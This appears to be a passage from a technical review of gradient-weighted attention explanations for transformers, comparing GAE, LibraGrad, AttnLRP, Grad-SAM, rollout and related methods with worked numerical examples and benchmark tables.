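The integral is the average gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input. In the small example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, which means that the contributions of all inputs add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

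Hao and colleagues applied the method to attention. They scale all the attention maps of a layer from zero to their actual values in 20 steps, average the gradients over the steps and multiply the average by the attention weights. GAE's product corresponds to using only the gradient from the last step.

Two of their experiments suggest that the attributions identify something BERT depends on. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they removed 90% of BERT's heads, starting with the least important. The model kept about 60% accuracy when they ranked heads with the integrated score, and about 40% with Michel, Levy and Neubig's score, which uses a single gradient. They also inserted word patterns with high attributions into other examples. Adding one pattern to the first sentence cut accuracy from 82.87% to 0.8% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first.

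Choosing the baseline is difficult. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image and recommend checking that the model's score for it is close to zero. For attention, Hao and colleagues use weights of zero. But the model never produces a row of attention weights that sums to 0, so most of the path consists of states that never occur. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) also argues that zero attention isn't neutral, because the residual connections and other heads remain active, which can add offsets to the attributions and make them harder to interpret.

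Averaging over a path can make GAE worse. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) combined Integrated Gradients with several gradient-based methods and tested them on ViT-Large, a bigger version of ViT-Base. They removed patches, starting with the most relevant, and scored each method by how quickly accuracy fell, with higher scores being better. GAE scored 51.8 alone and 43.6 with Integrated Gradients.

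Mehri and colleagues trace the problem to LayerNorm, which transformers apply in every layer. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a token's vector from each entry and divides the result by the standard deviation, so doubling all the entries leaves the output the same. On a path from a zero vector to the real one, nearly all the change in the output therefore happens in the first tiny stretch. A calculation with 20 or 50 evenly spaced steps misses this change and finds gradients near zero in the direction of the path. They prove that this happens for any fixed number of steps as the small constant in LayerNorm's divisor approaches zero. Integrated Gradients is complete in theory, but in their checks on seven large models, the sum of its contributions differed from the model's output by 6.2 on average, not much better than the 8.3 for plain input times gradient.

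### Unbalanced gradients and their repair

LayerNorm distorts ordinary gradients as well. Mehri and colleagues start from a property they call FullGrad-completeness. A network has it if multiplying the input and every bias term by their gradients, and adding up the results, gives exactly the output:

f(x) = (∂f/∂x) · x + Σ (∂f/∂b) · b

Networks built from linear operations and ReLU activations have this property. Mehri and colleagues think this is why gradient-based explanations worked well on older image classifiers. Transformers lack the property because several of their operations multiply or divide quantities that all depend on the input.

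Scaling the input to LayerNorm barely changes its output, so input times gradient sums to almost zero even though the output is far from zero. Multiplication can instead make the contributions too large. If both factors grow by 1%, their product grows by about 2%, so input times gradient counts the output twice. Attention multiplies weights and values that both depend on the input, so gradients flow back through both. Gated activations in the feed-forward networks, such as SiLU, multiply a number by a gate that depends on the same number. For an input of 1, SiLU outputs 0.731, but input times gradient is 0.928.

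LibraGrad repairs this by changing only the backward pass. It treats LayerNorm's divisor, the gates and the attention weights as constants when computing gradients. Where a network multiplies two complete branches, LibraGrad halves the gradient of each. The model's prediction stays the same and the calculation takes no longer. The changes were tested with FullGrad, which multiplies the input and every bias term by their gradients and adds up the results. With the changes, this total matched the models' outputs with an error of 0.0, compared with an average error of 11.0 without them.

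However, the repair treats attention weights as constants, which removes part of a patch's influence from the gradients. A patch can affect the answer by changing the queries and keys that determine where later layers attend. GAE can still compute a gradient for each attention weight, but that gradient no longer includes the effect of a change in one layer on the attention weights of later layers.

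Mehri and colleagues tested the repair on ViT-Base with 1,000 pictures from ImageNet. They took patches out of the input completely, because a patch painted black can still contain information or look like an object. The scores measure how fast accuracy fell when they removed the most relevant patches first, and higher is better:

| Method | Original gradients | Repaired gradients |
|---|---|---|
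| GAE | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 |
| Input times gradient | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| Raw attention | 44.6 | not applicable |
| AttnLRP | 38.5 | not applicable |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | not tested |
| Random order | 26.5 | not applicable |

FullGrad+ extends FullGrad by adding input times gradient at every layer. It gained 18.9 points from the repair, while GAE gained 3.4. GAE probably gains less because it multiplies gradients only by attention weights, not by the vectors that LayerNorm rescales. The distortion therefore reaches it only through the layers between an attention map and the logit. GAE was already well ahead of the other methods in the table with the original gradients.

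With repaired gradients, FullGrad+ overtakes GAE even though it makes no special use of attention. Mehri and colleagues conclude that transformers may not need their own explanation methods. The lead is only 1.5 points on ImageNet but wider elsewhere. On MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays, the repair raised FullGrad+ from 32.8 to 43.2 and GAE only from 30.0 to 30.1.

To find out which distortions matter most, the researchers left out parts of the repair for FullGrad+ on another vision transformer, EVA2-S. The full repair scored 71.7. The score fell to 49.9 without the LayerNorm part, almost as low as the 48.0 with no repair. It was 65.2 without the attention part and 71.6 without the part for gated activations. Gated activations break completeness in theory, but in practice most of their gates are almost fully open or closed, so they behave like constants.

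AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the older rule-based approach that GAE dropped, passing relevance backwards with a specific rule for each operation in a transformer. It keeps the path through the queries and keys, which LibraGrad cuts off. *Matryoshka attribution* describes AttnLRP as handling this path with a half rule, also used for gates, that divides the credit for a product equally between its factors. In principle, AttnLRP can therefore credit a patch for directing attention as well as for supplying content.

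That advantage did not consistently produce better scores in Mehri and colleagues' tests. AttnLRP scored almost 20 points below GAE on ViT-Base. On EVA2-S, AttnLRP scored 63.5 and GAE scored 40.7, which was lower than even raw attention's 50.8. On FlexiViT-L, which accepts patches of different sizes, GAE scored 53.0 and AttnLRP 21.8, barely above the 19.2 for a random order. Repaired FullGrad+ beat both methods on all three models. The ranking from ViT-Base may not hold for a new architecture, so choosing a method for one requires a deletion test on the new model.

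## Removing negative values and averaging the heads

After the multiplication, a layer still has one table of products for each head. GAE reduces these to a single map:

Ā = E_h((∇A ⊙ A)⁺)

Here ∇A contains the gradients, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The raised plus sign keeps positive products and sets negative ones to zero. E_h is the mean over the heads, which in ViT-Base turns 12 tables of 197 by 197 products into one 197 by 197 table.

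Attention heads differ in importance. Chefer et al. cite Voita et al. (2019) on this point and argue that a plain average of attention maps distorts the result. When the maps are weighted by their gradients before averaging, a head that barely affects the class score adds almost nothing to the mean.

In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much heads can differ. They scored maps by restoring and removing pixels in order of relevance and tracking the model's output. Compared with using all heads, using only the quarter with the most concentrated attention raised the score by 0.264 on average, while using only the most diffuse quarter lowered it by 0.091, though both effects varied widely.

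GAE sets negative products to zero because a negative product means that a token's content lowers the score of the chosen class, and GAE is meant to show what supports that class. Chefer and colleagues say little more about this step than that they follow their earlier method, transformer attribution.

Some papers take the positive part of the gradient alone. For GAE this makes no difference, because attention weights are never negative and so the product has the same sign as the gradient. It would matter for transformer attribution, where the LRP relevance can be negative. For example, a gradient of −2 times a relevance of −0.1 gives 0.2, which is kept even though the gradient is negative.

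In the two-head example, the products for token a were 0.30 and 0.10, and those for token b were 0.20 and −0.60. GAE changes the −0.60 to zero and then averages. Other rules give different results:

| Rule | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Average the raw attention weights | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Clamp, then average (GAE) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average the signed products | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Average, then clamp | 0.20 | 0 |
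| Average the absolute products | 0.20 | 0.40 |

To first order, removing b's content from both heads would raise the logit by 0.40, but GAE shows b as mild support for the class, half as bright as a. Grad-CAM adds its maps before it sets negative values to zero, and using that order here would leave b dark.

### What the filter gains

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Grad-SAM* why keeping negative values can go wrong. Their method sets negative gradients to zero, then scores each word in BERT by summing attention times gradient over a whole row of the attention map and over all 144 heads. They found that many attention weights were close to zero but had negative gradients. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives a tiny negative product, but together these products can outweigh the few larger positive ones. For example, if a word has two products of 0.05 and 200 of −0.001,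 its total is −0.10 with the negative products and 0.10 without them.

To test the filter, Barkan and colleagues kept only the top-ranked words of each text, masked the rest and ran the classifier again. They kept 20% of the words in news articles and 30% in film reviews. The figures are F1 scores:

| Ranking | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, nothing masked | 0.942 | 0.957 |
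| Attention times gradient, signs kept | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| Raw attention | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Positive gradients alone | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Attention times positive gradients | 0.921 | 0.949 |

When negative values were kept, the product of gradient and attention did worse than raw attention. Removing them accounts for most of the improvement, and multiplying by the attention weight adds at most 0.01 to what the positive gradients achieve alone. The filter also did better on all four datasets in a test that masked the top 20% of words. On short film-review sentences, accuracy fell by 19.5 points with the filter and 15.2 without it.

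The effect is probably smaller in GAE because fewer small negatives can add up. GAE averages 12 products for each entry of a layer's map, whereas Grad-SAM sums thousands for each word.

Results on images also favour the filter, though most of them measure whether a map covers the right object. That is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues found that removing the clamp from Grad-CAM raised its localisation error by 15.3%. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) explains models that write text about a picture, using the gradients of the attention weights but not the weights themselves. On LLaVA, one of these models, keeping only positive gradients in the last layer raised the overlap with hand-drawn object outlines from 24.54 to 33.05. The gain was 2 points on Florence-2 and only 0.65 on PaliGemma.

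### What the filter loses

A dark patch in a GAE map may have either lowered the class score or had no effect on it. In a picture of a cat and a dog, a good GAE map for "cat" leaves both the dog and the wall behind it dark, even though the dog may have lowered the "cat" score considerably while the wall had no effect.

Removing negative values also prevents heads from cancelling each other out. Chefer and colleagues criticised attention rollout, which multiplies the raw attention maps of successive layers, for mixing positive and negative contributions, so that tokens look relevant when their contributions should have cancelled out. GAE has a similar problem, because it removes the negative contributions that would have cancelled token b's positive ones, so token b still looks relevant.

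The lack of cancellation can also leave a faint glow on the background. Suppose a patch of wall has no consistent effect, and its products in the 12 heads vary randomly around zero, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The signed average is usually within about 0.3σ of zero. The clamped average is around 0.4σ, because clamping removes the negative values that would offset the positive ones. Real products are unlikely to follow this distribution exactly, but clamping always biases the average upwards.

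The filter's cutoff at zero is also partly arbitrary. Because each row of attention weights sums to 1, adding a constant to all of the row's gradients makes no practical difference, but it can change a product's sign. Subtracting 0.5 from all the gradients in the two-head example changes the products for a to 0 in both heads and those for b to 0.10 and −0.90. GAE then scores a at 0 and b at 0.05, so b appears brighter even though it opposes the class. The signed average still ranks a above b, with scores of 0 and −0.40.

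### The faithfulness violation test

Liu, Li and colleagues developed a test for mistakes of this kind in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They take the token with the largest explanation weight, ignoring its sign, and remove it. They then compute

ΔC = confidence with the token − confidence without it

ΔC should be positive if the explanation gave the token a positive weight, because removing the token should make the model less confident, and negative if the weight was negative. Any other result counts as a violation.

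Liu and colleagues removed tokens in three ways and averaged the results. They cut the token out of the sequence, set the attention weights on it to zero, or replaced it with a mask token (a vector of zeros for image regions). They tested nine explanation methods on eight models and six tasks. Only two of the models were transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which both answer questions about pictures, so the results for GAE come from these two:

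| Method | Violations on transformers |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 45.4% |
| Attention rollout | 43.4% |
| Attention times gradient, last layer | 28.7% |
| Transformer attribution | 26.5% |
| GAE | 21.2% |

Raw attention and rollout did little better than random weights. Removing GAE's top token still moved the model's confidence in the wrong direction about one time in five, though this was the lowest rate of all the methods.

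On the other models, which have a single attention layer, attention times gradient had a violation rate of only 6.9%, compared with 30.9% for raw attention. Liu and colleagues suspected that depth caused the difference between the models. When they added layers to text classifiers, violations became more frequent for almost every method.

They blame raw attention's poor results on its lack of negative weights, but GAE has none either. Their description of GAE mentions multiplying attention by its gradient, but not keeping only the positive part. If they used the published formula, GAE did better because tokens that oppose the answer rarely ranked first, not because it labelled them correctly.

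They also tested the gradient's sign and size separately, and each helped much less than the full gradient. On questions about pictures, raw attention had a violation rate of 40%. Multiplying it by the gradient's sign reduced this to 27%, by its absolute value to 25%, and by the full gradient to 6%.

The test checks only the top token, where the filter is least likely to do harm. In the two-head example, the top token is a, which does support the class, so GAE would pass even though it misrepresents b. The size of the change in confidence also doesn't affect the result, so a rise from 0.900 to 0.901 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring changes in confidence is a limitation, since a model may behave oddly when parts of the input are missing.

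*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) looks beyond the top token. It introduces SaCo, a measure that compares how much groups of pixels with different relevance scores contribute to the prediction. By this measure, attention-based methods were generally more faithful than others, and adding gradients or combining several layers improved them further. These results support GAE's use of gradients and multiple layers, but they don't isolate the effect of removing negative values.

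The violation test is still in use. Buratti and colleagues applied it to ViT-Base using 5,000 ImageNet images. Transformer attribution had a violation rate of 19 to 23%, depending on how they replaced the removed pixels. Their own method, GradSkip, had a rate of 11 to 14%. They didn't test GAE.

GradSkip's result casts some doubt on the idea that a method needs to use the sign, because GradSkip uses only the sizes of gradients and never records whether a patch supports or opposes the class. One possible reason for its low rate is that most ImageNet pictures contain one main object, so there is little opposing evidence to confuse with support. The rate may also make GradSkip look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose its settings on the ImageNet validation set, which also supplied the test pictures.

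### Full and absolute gradients

In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen ask why nearly everyone keeps only the positive gradients. (Two of them also wrote the critique of GAE mentioned at the start.) They made two versions of GAE that change only this step. One keeps the gradient's sign, and the other uses its absolute value.

Maps made with the absolute gradient are no longer class-specific. A patch that raises the "cat" score and lowers the "dog" score by the same amount is equally bright in the maps for both classes. Cui, Fan and Chen use such maps to study what the transformer attends to regardless of the classifier's decision. In their pictures, the maps highlight every object the model has learned to recognise and leave out the background. Selvaraju and colleagues had tried absolute gradients in Grad-CAM, where they reduced the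 localisation error by 1.5%. But the maps looked slightly worse, and pictures with a single class can hardly reveal a loss of class-specificity.

The full gradient works well on pictures with two objects. For a zebra beside an elephant, it gives positive values to the animal the user asks about and negative values to the other. GAE often gives the other animal some positive relevance too, and its maps have noisier backgrounds.

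The full gradient fails on pictures with one object. In a picture of a snail, it mainly highlights where the head meets the shell and leaves out much of the animal. Cui, Fan and Chen think this happens because the other 999 classes depend on the same part of the picture, so their combined influence produces a hard-to-interpret pattern. When they pasted a second animal into the picture, the map covered the whole snail.

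They then compared the full gradient with GAE in a deletion test on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each joined to a picture of a zebra. When they masked the most relevant patches first, the two methods performed about equally well. When they masked the least relevant first, the full gradient was clearly better, because it removed the zebra first and the model initially recognised the original object more often. This is a real advantage, but every test picture contained a competing object, which is the situation where the full gradient works best.

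Signed maps can also compare two classes. In one example, the model classified a photograph labelled "kite" (the bird of prey) as a bald eagle. Cui, Fan and Chen replaced the single class score with one based on the difference between the two logits and found that the white head, the bald eagle's best-known feature, counted as evidence for "kite". They traced this to the training data, where the kite category contained many pictures of bald eagles. The heatmap they show for GAE, which uses a single class score and keeps only positive values, did not reveal the problem.

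*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) keeps the signs in a different way. Its method, BiCAM, uses the CLS token's attention row in the last 8 of ViT-Base's 12 layers. For each patch, it multiplies the attention weight by the dot product of the patch's value vector and the gradient. GAE starts from the same signed product, except that BiCAM uses a softmax setting that makes the attention weights more even. BiCAM then adds the products over heads and layers without removing any.

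They scored the maps by removing patches in order of relevance, once from the top and once from the bottom, and taking the difference between the two results. Higher is better:

| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| AG-CAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

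AG-CAM is another method that combines attention with gradients. BiCAM's lead over it was larger on the two datasets whose images contain several objects, where opposing evidence should matter most. On ImageNet, AG-CAM was slightly better at finding the most important patches, and BiCAM's advantage came entirely from ranking the least important ones. That resembles the result with the pasted zebras.

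The negative regions are also informative, though less reliably than the positive ones. Su and Luo measured how much the negative regions overlapped with outlines of the objects the user had not asked about. The overlap was 0.26 on VOC and 0.11 on COCO, compared with 0.37 and 0.30 for the positive regions and the requested object. They caution that a negative value doesn't prove that removing the patch would raise the score.

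BiCAM's results cast some doubt on Cui, Fan and Chen's explanation for the failure on single objects. BiCAM also keeps the signs and uses a single class score, yet it scored well on ImageNet, and its map of a grasshopper marked the insect as positive and the background as negative. But BiCAM adds the layers, while GAE and its full-gradient version multiply them. Multiplying −0.2 in one layer by −0.3 in the next gives +0.06, so two opposing values turn into support. The positive filter prevents this, which may be a better reason for using it than any that Chefer and colleagues give. Nobody has compared the two explanations directly, and BiCAM differs from GAE in too many other ways for its results to settle the question.

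### One score per head

*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) uses gradients only to weight the attention heads. It scores each head by the sum of the absolute values of its gradients, or by the square root of the sum of their squares, and divides that score by the total over all heads to get the head's weight. It then applies attention rollout to the weighted attention maps.

Weighting heads by their absolute gradients ignores the sign, so a head that strongly opposes the class counts as much as one that strongly supports it. In the CLS row of the two-head example, the absolute gradients add up to 1.5 in both heads. Each head gets a weight of 0.5, so a and b both score 0.40, as they do with raw attention. GAE at least reduces b's score to half of a's.

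Jo and colleagues tested GMAR on a ViT-Large model with small pictures from 200 classes, and it improved on plain rollout in all four of their measures. In one, the model was given only the highlighted parts of each picture. It became more confident for 46.2% of pictures with rollout and about 56% with GMAR, but 65.8% with Grad-CAM. Their results show that weighting the heads helps rollout, but they don't show that one weight per head is enough, because they did not compare GMAR with GAE.

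### Filters that remove small values

GAE's filter depends only on the sign of a product and keeps a positive value however small it is. Threshold filters remove values because they are small. The "discard ratio" in Jacob Gildenblat's code for explaining vision transformers works this way. A ratio of 0.9 sets the lowest 90% of the values in a layer's map to zero before the code combines the layers. (Thresholding a finished heatmap to outline an object is a separate step.)

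The two filters make different mistakes. In head 2 of the example, b has the largest attention weight and the most negative gradient. A threshold on the raw attention weights would keep b and might remove a, while GAE's filter removes b from that head.

A threshold can also hide evidence that is spread over a large area. Suppose a model recognises a seabird in a picture of 100 patches. Ten patches on the bird's head have a relevance of 0.02 each, or 0.20 in total. The other 90 patches show water and have a relevance of 0.005 each, or 0.45 in total. With a discard ratio of 0.9, only the head remains on the map, even though the water provided more than two thirds of the relevance. A reader checking whether the model relied on the background would wrongly conclude that it did not. GAE's sign filter keeps all 100 patches, so the water still appears as weak relevance across most of the map.

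The highlighting on the water could also be noise left by clamping, and we can't tell which from the map alone. Masking all the water and running the model again would show whether the water affected the output.

Removing small values can still help if the cut is mild. GradSkip ignores a head's gradient score if it falls below a chosen fraction of the highest score in the same layer. Buratti and colleagues varied this fraction and scored each setting by the difference between restoring and removing pixels, where higher is better. The score was 0.37 with no threshold, 0.45 with the threshold at a quarter of the highest gradient score, 0.38 at half, and 0.32 when only the strongest head's gradient score remained. They conclude that aggressive filtering discards secondary heads that carry essential information. Their threshold applies to whole heads, so the best setting is weak evidence of how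 many individual attention weights one can safely delete.

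## Combining the layers into one map

After averaging the heads, GAE has one table per layer. The CLS row of the last table shows which tokens supported the class at the final step, but by then each patch's vector also holds content from other patches. Mapping the image therefore requires tracing that content back to the patches it came from.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) saw the effect of this mixing in a small text model. The model's attention weights formed distinct patterns only in the first couple of layers and were almost uniform above the third. Abnar and Zuidema think the deeper vectors may all carry similar information, so it hardly matters which ones a token draws on.

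Attention may mix content between positions less than its weights suggest. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which a simple trained mapping could still identify the original word from a deep layer's vector with high accuracy. It also cites studies which found that in BERT the residual connection matters much more than the attention output added to it. A good method should therefore track content as it moves between positions without overstating how much moves.

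### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods that use only raw attention weights, averaged over the heads. Both first add the residual connection to each layer's map:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each position is assumed to keep half of its own content and take the other half from attention, so every row still sums to 1.

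Attention rollout multiplies these maps from layer to layer. Take a network with two layers and a picture that includes a cat's ear and a patch of sky. In layer 2, the CLS row of Â is 0.7 for CLS itself, 0.2 for the sky and 0.1 for the ear. In layer 1, the ear's share is 0.05 in the CLS row, 0.3 in the sky's row and 0.8 in its own row. The ear's content can reach the final CLS vector through any of the three positions, so rollout multiplies the shares along each path and adds the results:

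0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.175

Attention flow treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, so the ear's score is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.35. In deeper networks, paths share pipes, and an algorithm has to find the largest total flow. Computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and Chefer and colleagues considered the method too slow for large-scale tests.

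Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a transformer with 6 layers that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a token for unknown words and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores in the CLS row, averaged over 2,000 sentences:

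| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 (last) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Both methods clearly beat raw attention from the last layer, the one researchers usually display. But raw attention from the first layer did almost as well as either, at 0.69. This fits the account of mixing, since the first layer's weights still refer to separate words. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using the last layer than for the need to combine layers.

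The gains almost disappeared on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that the researchers used to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They compared the attention scores with input gradients instead of blanking out words. The correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 in the 6-layer model. With only 100 sentences and a standard deviation of about 0.2, the small differences on DistilBERT could be due to chance.

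Like raw attention, rollout ignores the value vectors and gives every class the same map. Ferrando and colleagues also criticise its fixed 50:50 split between attention and the residual connection. Their method, ALTI, replaces the attention weights with estimates of how much each token contributes to the output of the attention step, including the residual connection. ALTI scales these estimates so that each row of a layer's matrix sums to 1, then multiplies the layers' matrices together as rollout does. In deletion tests on three text models, ALTI did better than rollout and several gradient-based methods, but the paper does not compare it with GAE.

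Multiplying many maps can also blur the result. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) study this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows of the rollout table. It is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when at least two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens. They show that if the coefficient is small, every row is close to the same average row. The CLS row then shows which tokens spread widely through the network, and little that is specific to CLS.

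In Biccari and colleagues' transformers, which predict a person's age from metabolic and clinical measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. The researchers therefore use rollout to study how attention spreads content and don't treat it as a faithful explanation. They didn't test image classifiers, so it is unclear how far the rows converge in a ViT.

### GAE's update rule

GAE keeps the idea of multiplying layers but uses its gradient-weighted maps Ā instead of the raw ones. It stores the result in a relevance map R, where the entry in row i and column j is how much input token j counts for position i. R starts as the identity matrix, because before the first layer each token contains only itself. Then, for each layer from first to last, GAE applies

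R ← R + ĀR

Chefer and colleagues add the old R to account for the residual connection. They multiply Ā by R because the tokens that a position draws on already contain information from other tokens. If position i draws on position k, i also receives a share of the relevance that each token already has for k.

After the last layer, GAE reads the CLS row. Unlike rollout, it doesn't halve anything, and in a model with only self-attention it doesn't rescale the rows to sum to 1.

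The two-head example gave a CLS row of (0, 0.20, 0.10) for the tokens CLS, a and b. Suppose this comes from layer 2, the last layer. All other rows of Ā₂ are zero, because the classifier reads only the CLS token's final vector, so the other positions' attention in that layer can't affect the score. Suppose layer 1 has this map:

| Ā₁ | CLS | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
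| b | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

After layer 1, R is the identity plus Ā₁. Its rows are (1, 0.05, 0.05) for CLS, (0, 1.1, 0.2) for a and (0, 0, 1.1) for b. Layer 2 then changes the CLS row to

(1, 0.05, 0.05) + 0.20 × (0, 1.1, 0.2) + 0.10 × (0, 0, 1.1) = (1, 0.27, 0.20)

GAE drops the 1 for the CLS token itself and shows a at 0.27 and b at 0.20. Each score has two parts:

- For a, the CLS rows of the two layers add up to 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The product 0.20 × 0.1 adds 0.02.
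- For b, the CLS rows add up to 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The products 0.20 × 0.2 and 0.10 × 0.1 add 0.05.

The product 0.20 × 0.2 represents content that a took from b in layer 1 and passed on to CLS in layer 2.

Applying the update rule at every layer is the same as multiplying the matrices (I + Ā) of all the layers. For 12 layers, multiplying out the brackets gives 4,096 terms. One is the identity, 12 are single-layer maps, and the other 4,083 are products of two or more maps.

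### The objection to multiplying contributions

In September 2026, Cui and Fan argued that these products make no sense. Rollout can multiply attention weights because they are shares, and a fifth of a third is a fifteenth. But GAE first multiplies each weight by its gradient, which gives a contribution to the output, in the output's units. If a model predicts an object's length in metres, each entry of Ā is in metres, a product of two entries is in square metres, and a product of three is in cubic metres. GAE adds all of these together.

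They use a toy network of three tokens and three layers to demonstrate that the entries are contributions. The network has only attention and residual connections, with no bias terms or nonlinear steps. They multiply each number in a layer's map, including those that represent the residual connection, by its gradient and add up the results. For every layer, the total is 0.0955, which is exactly the network's output.

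The gradient at a layer also reflects everything that happens after that layer. In the two-layer example, the 0.2 in Ā₁ already estimates how much b raises the class score through a, including a's later effect on CLS. GAE then multiplies this 0.2 by 0.20 for the step from a to CLS, which counts that step twice.

One consequence is that the ranking of patches can depend on the scale of the output. Suppose someone multiplies the final classifier's weights and bias terms by 10. Every logit becomes ten times as large, so the model still chooses the same class for every picture. All the gradients also become ten times as large, and so do the entries of Ā. The single-layer terms therefore grow by a factor of 10, but the products of two layers grow by a factor of 100:

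a = 2.5 + 2 = 4.5

b = 1.5 + 5 = 6.5

Token b now ranks above a, although the two models always choose the same class. In this example the order switches once the scale factor exceeds 3⅓.

Something similar can happen when a user explains the model's probability instead of its logit. In a two-class model with one logit, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. This factor is at most 0.25, and at 99% confidence it is about 0.01. The products then almost vanish, so the probability and logit maps can rank the same patches differently.

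Cui and Fan's example scales the input to the toy network while keeping the attention maps fixed. With small inputs, the single-layer terms for the two patches are 0.0472 and 0.0496, and the products add only 0.0010 and 0.0013. With inputs 10,000 times as large, the single-layer terms are about 470 and 500, while the products are about 4.8 million and 8.6 million. The second patch goes from about 6% brighter than the first to 79% brighter. This is an extreme case, because in a real transformer the attention maps would change with the input and LayerNorm would cancel most of the scaling.

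### How large the products are in practice

Cui and Fan think GAE works because the entries of Ā are usually tiny and their products are even smaller, which in effect leaves a plain sum of the CLS rows of all layers. They checked this on ViT-Base with 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The mean of the 2.3 billion entries was 0.0000212, and only four were 1 or more. They also removed patches, once in the order given by GAE and once in the order given by the plain sum, and the two curves were nearly identical.

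The sum of a whole row is better evidence than the mean entry, because each entry of a matrix product adds up 197 smaller products. If the CLS token draws on a patch whose row in an earlier layer sums to r, the products for that layer give other tokens a total of r times that patch's relevance. An average row in Cui and Fan's data sums to 197 × 0.0000212, or about 0.004. Even with 11 earlier layers, the products would add less than 5% to the single-layer terms.

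The figure could be much higher for important patches, because a layer's entries, which add up to about 0.82 on average, are probably not spread evenly. If half of that total fell in the rows of ten patches on the animal, each of those rows would sum to about 0.04. If the CLS token drew mainly on these patches, the products from 11 earlier layers could add around 45%. Cui and Fan don't report row sums, so the nearly identical curves are their stronger evidence that the products hardly matter in ViT-Base.

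Cui and Fan didn't repeat the removal experiment on the other two models they examined. In LXMERT, none of 160 million entries reached 0.5, but the standard deviation they report is too large to fit their counts, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. In DETR, which finds objects in pictures, the mean was 0.000003, yet 1,025 entries were 1 or more. If one factor in a product is at least 1, the product is at least as large as the other factor, so in DETR the products may well affect some maps. Their call to recheck applications of GAE seems reasonable for models like DETR but less urgent for ViT-Base.

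A user can check a map by dividing all the gradients by 1,000 before applying the update rule. This makes the products of different layers' maps negligible and leaves the plain sum of the layers. If the brightest patches change, the original ranking depended on the scale of the output.

If the products are negligible, GAE also barely corrects for mixing, which was the reason to multiply the layers. Suppose the sky patch receives content from the cat's ear in layer 2 and passes it to the CLS token in layer 12, with an entry of 0.05 in each layer. GAE gives the sky 0.05 and the ear only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the sky appears twenty times as bright as the ear, where the content came from. The map mostly shows where the CLS token picked up content, which may not be where that content started.

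There seems to be no published reply to Cui and Fan, and researchers still multiply gradient-weighted maps. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, do so for models that control robots from camera pictures and written instructions. For the part of the model that processes these inputs, they use a close variant of GAE's rule, but they first rescale each row to sum to 1 and then multiply each layer's map by a weight. The layer weights also sum to 1, and each depends on the size of the layer's gradients and on the layer's depth.

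Multiplying the output by 10 changes neither the rescaled rows nor the layer weights, so this version avoids the reversal in the example. The entries become shares again, so multiplying them is easier to justify. But a patch whose attention hardly affected the output gets the same row total as one whose attention affected it a great deal.

### Adding the layers

Adding the maps avoids the mismatch of units, since every term is a contribution to the same output. In a simplified network like Cui and Fan's, the plain sum of CLS rows has an exact meaning if no position attends to the CLS token. The CLS token's final vector is then its starting vector plus everything the layers added to it. Without the positive filter, the contributions from all layers would sum to the output minus the part due to the starting vector.

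Grad-SAM, the method from Barkan and colleagues, also adds layers, but it averages the positive products of every row, not just the CLS row. Leaving out the constant that turns the sum into an average, the rules give these scores in the two-layer example:

| Rule | a | b | a, output × 10 | b, output × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| GAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
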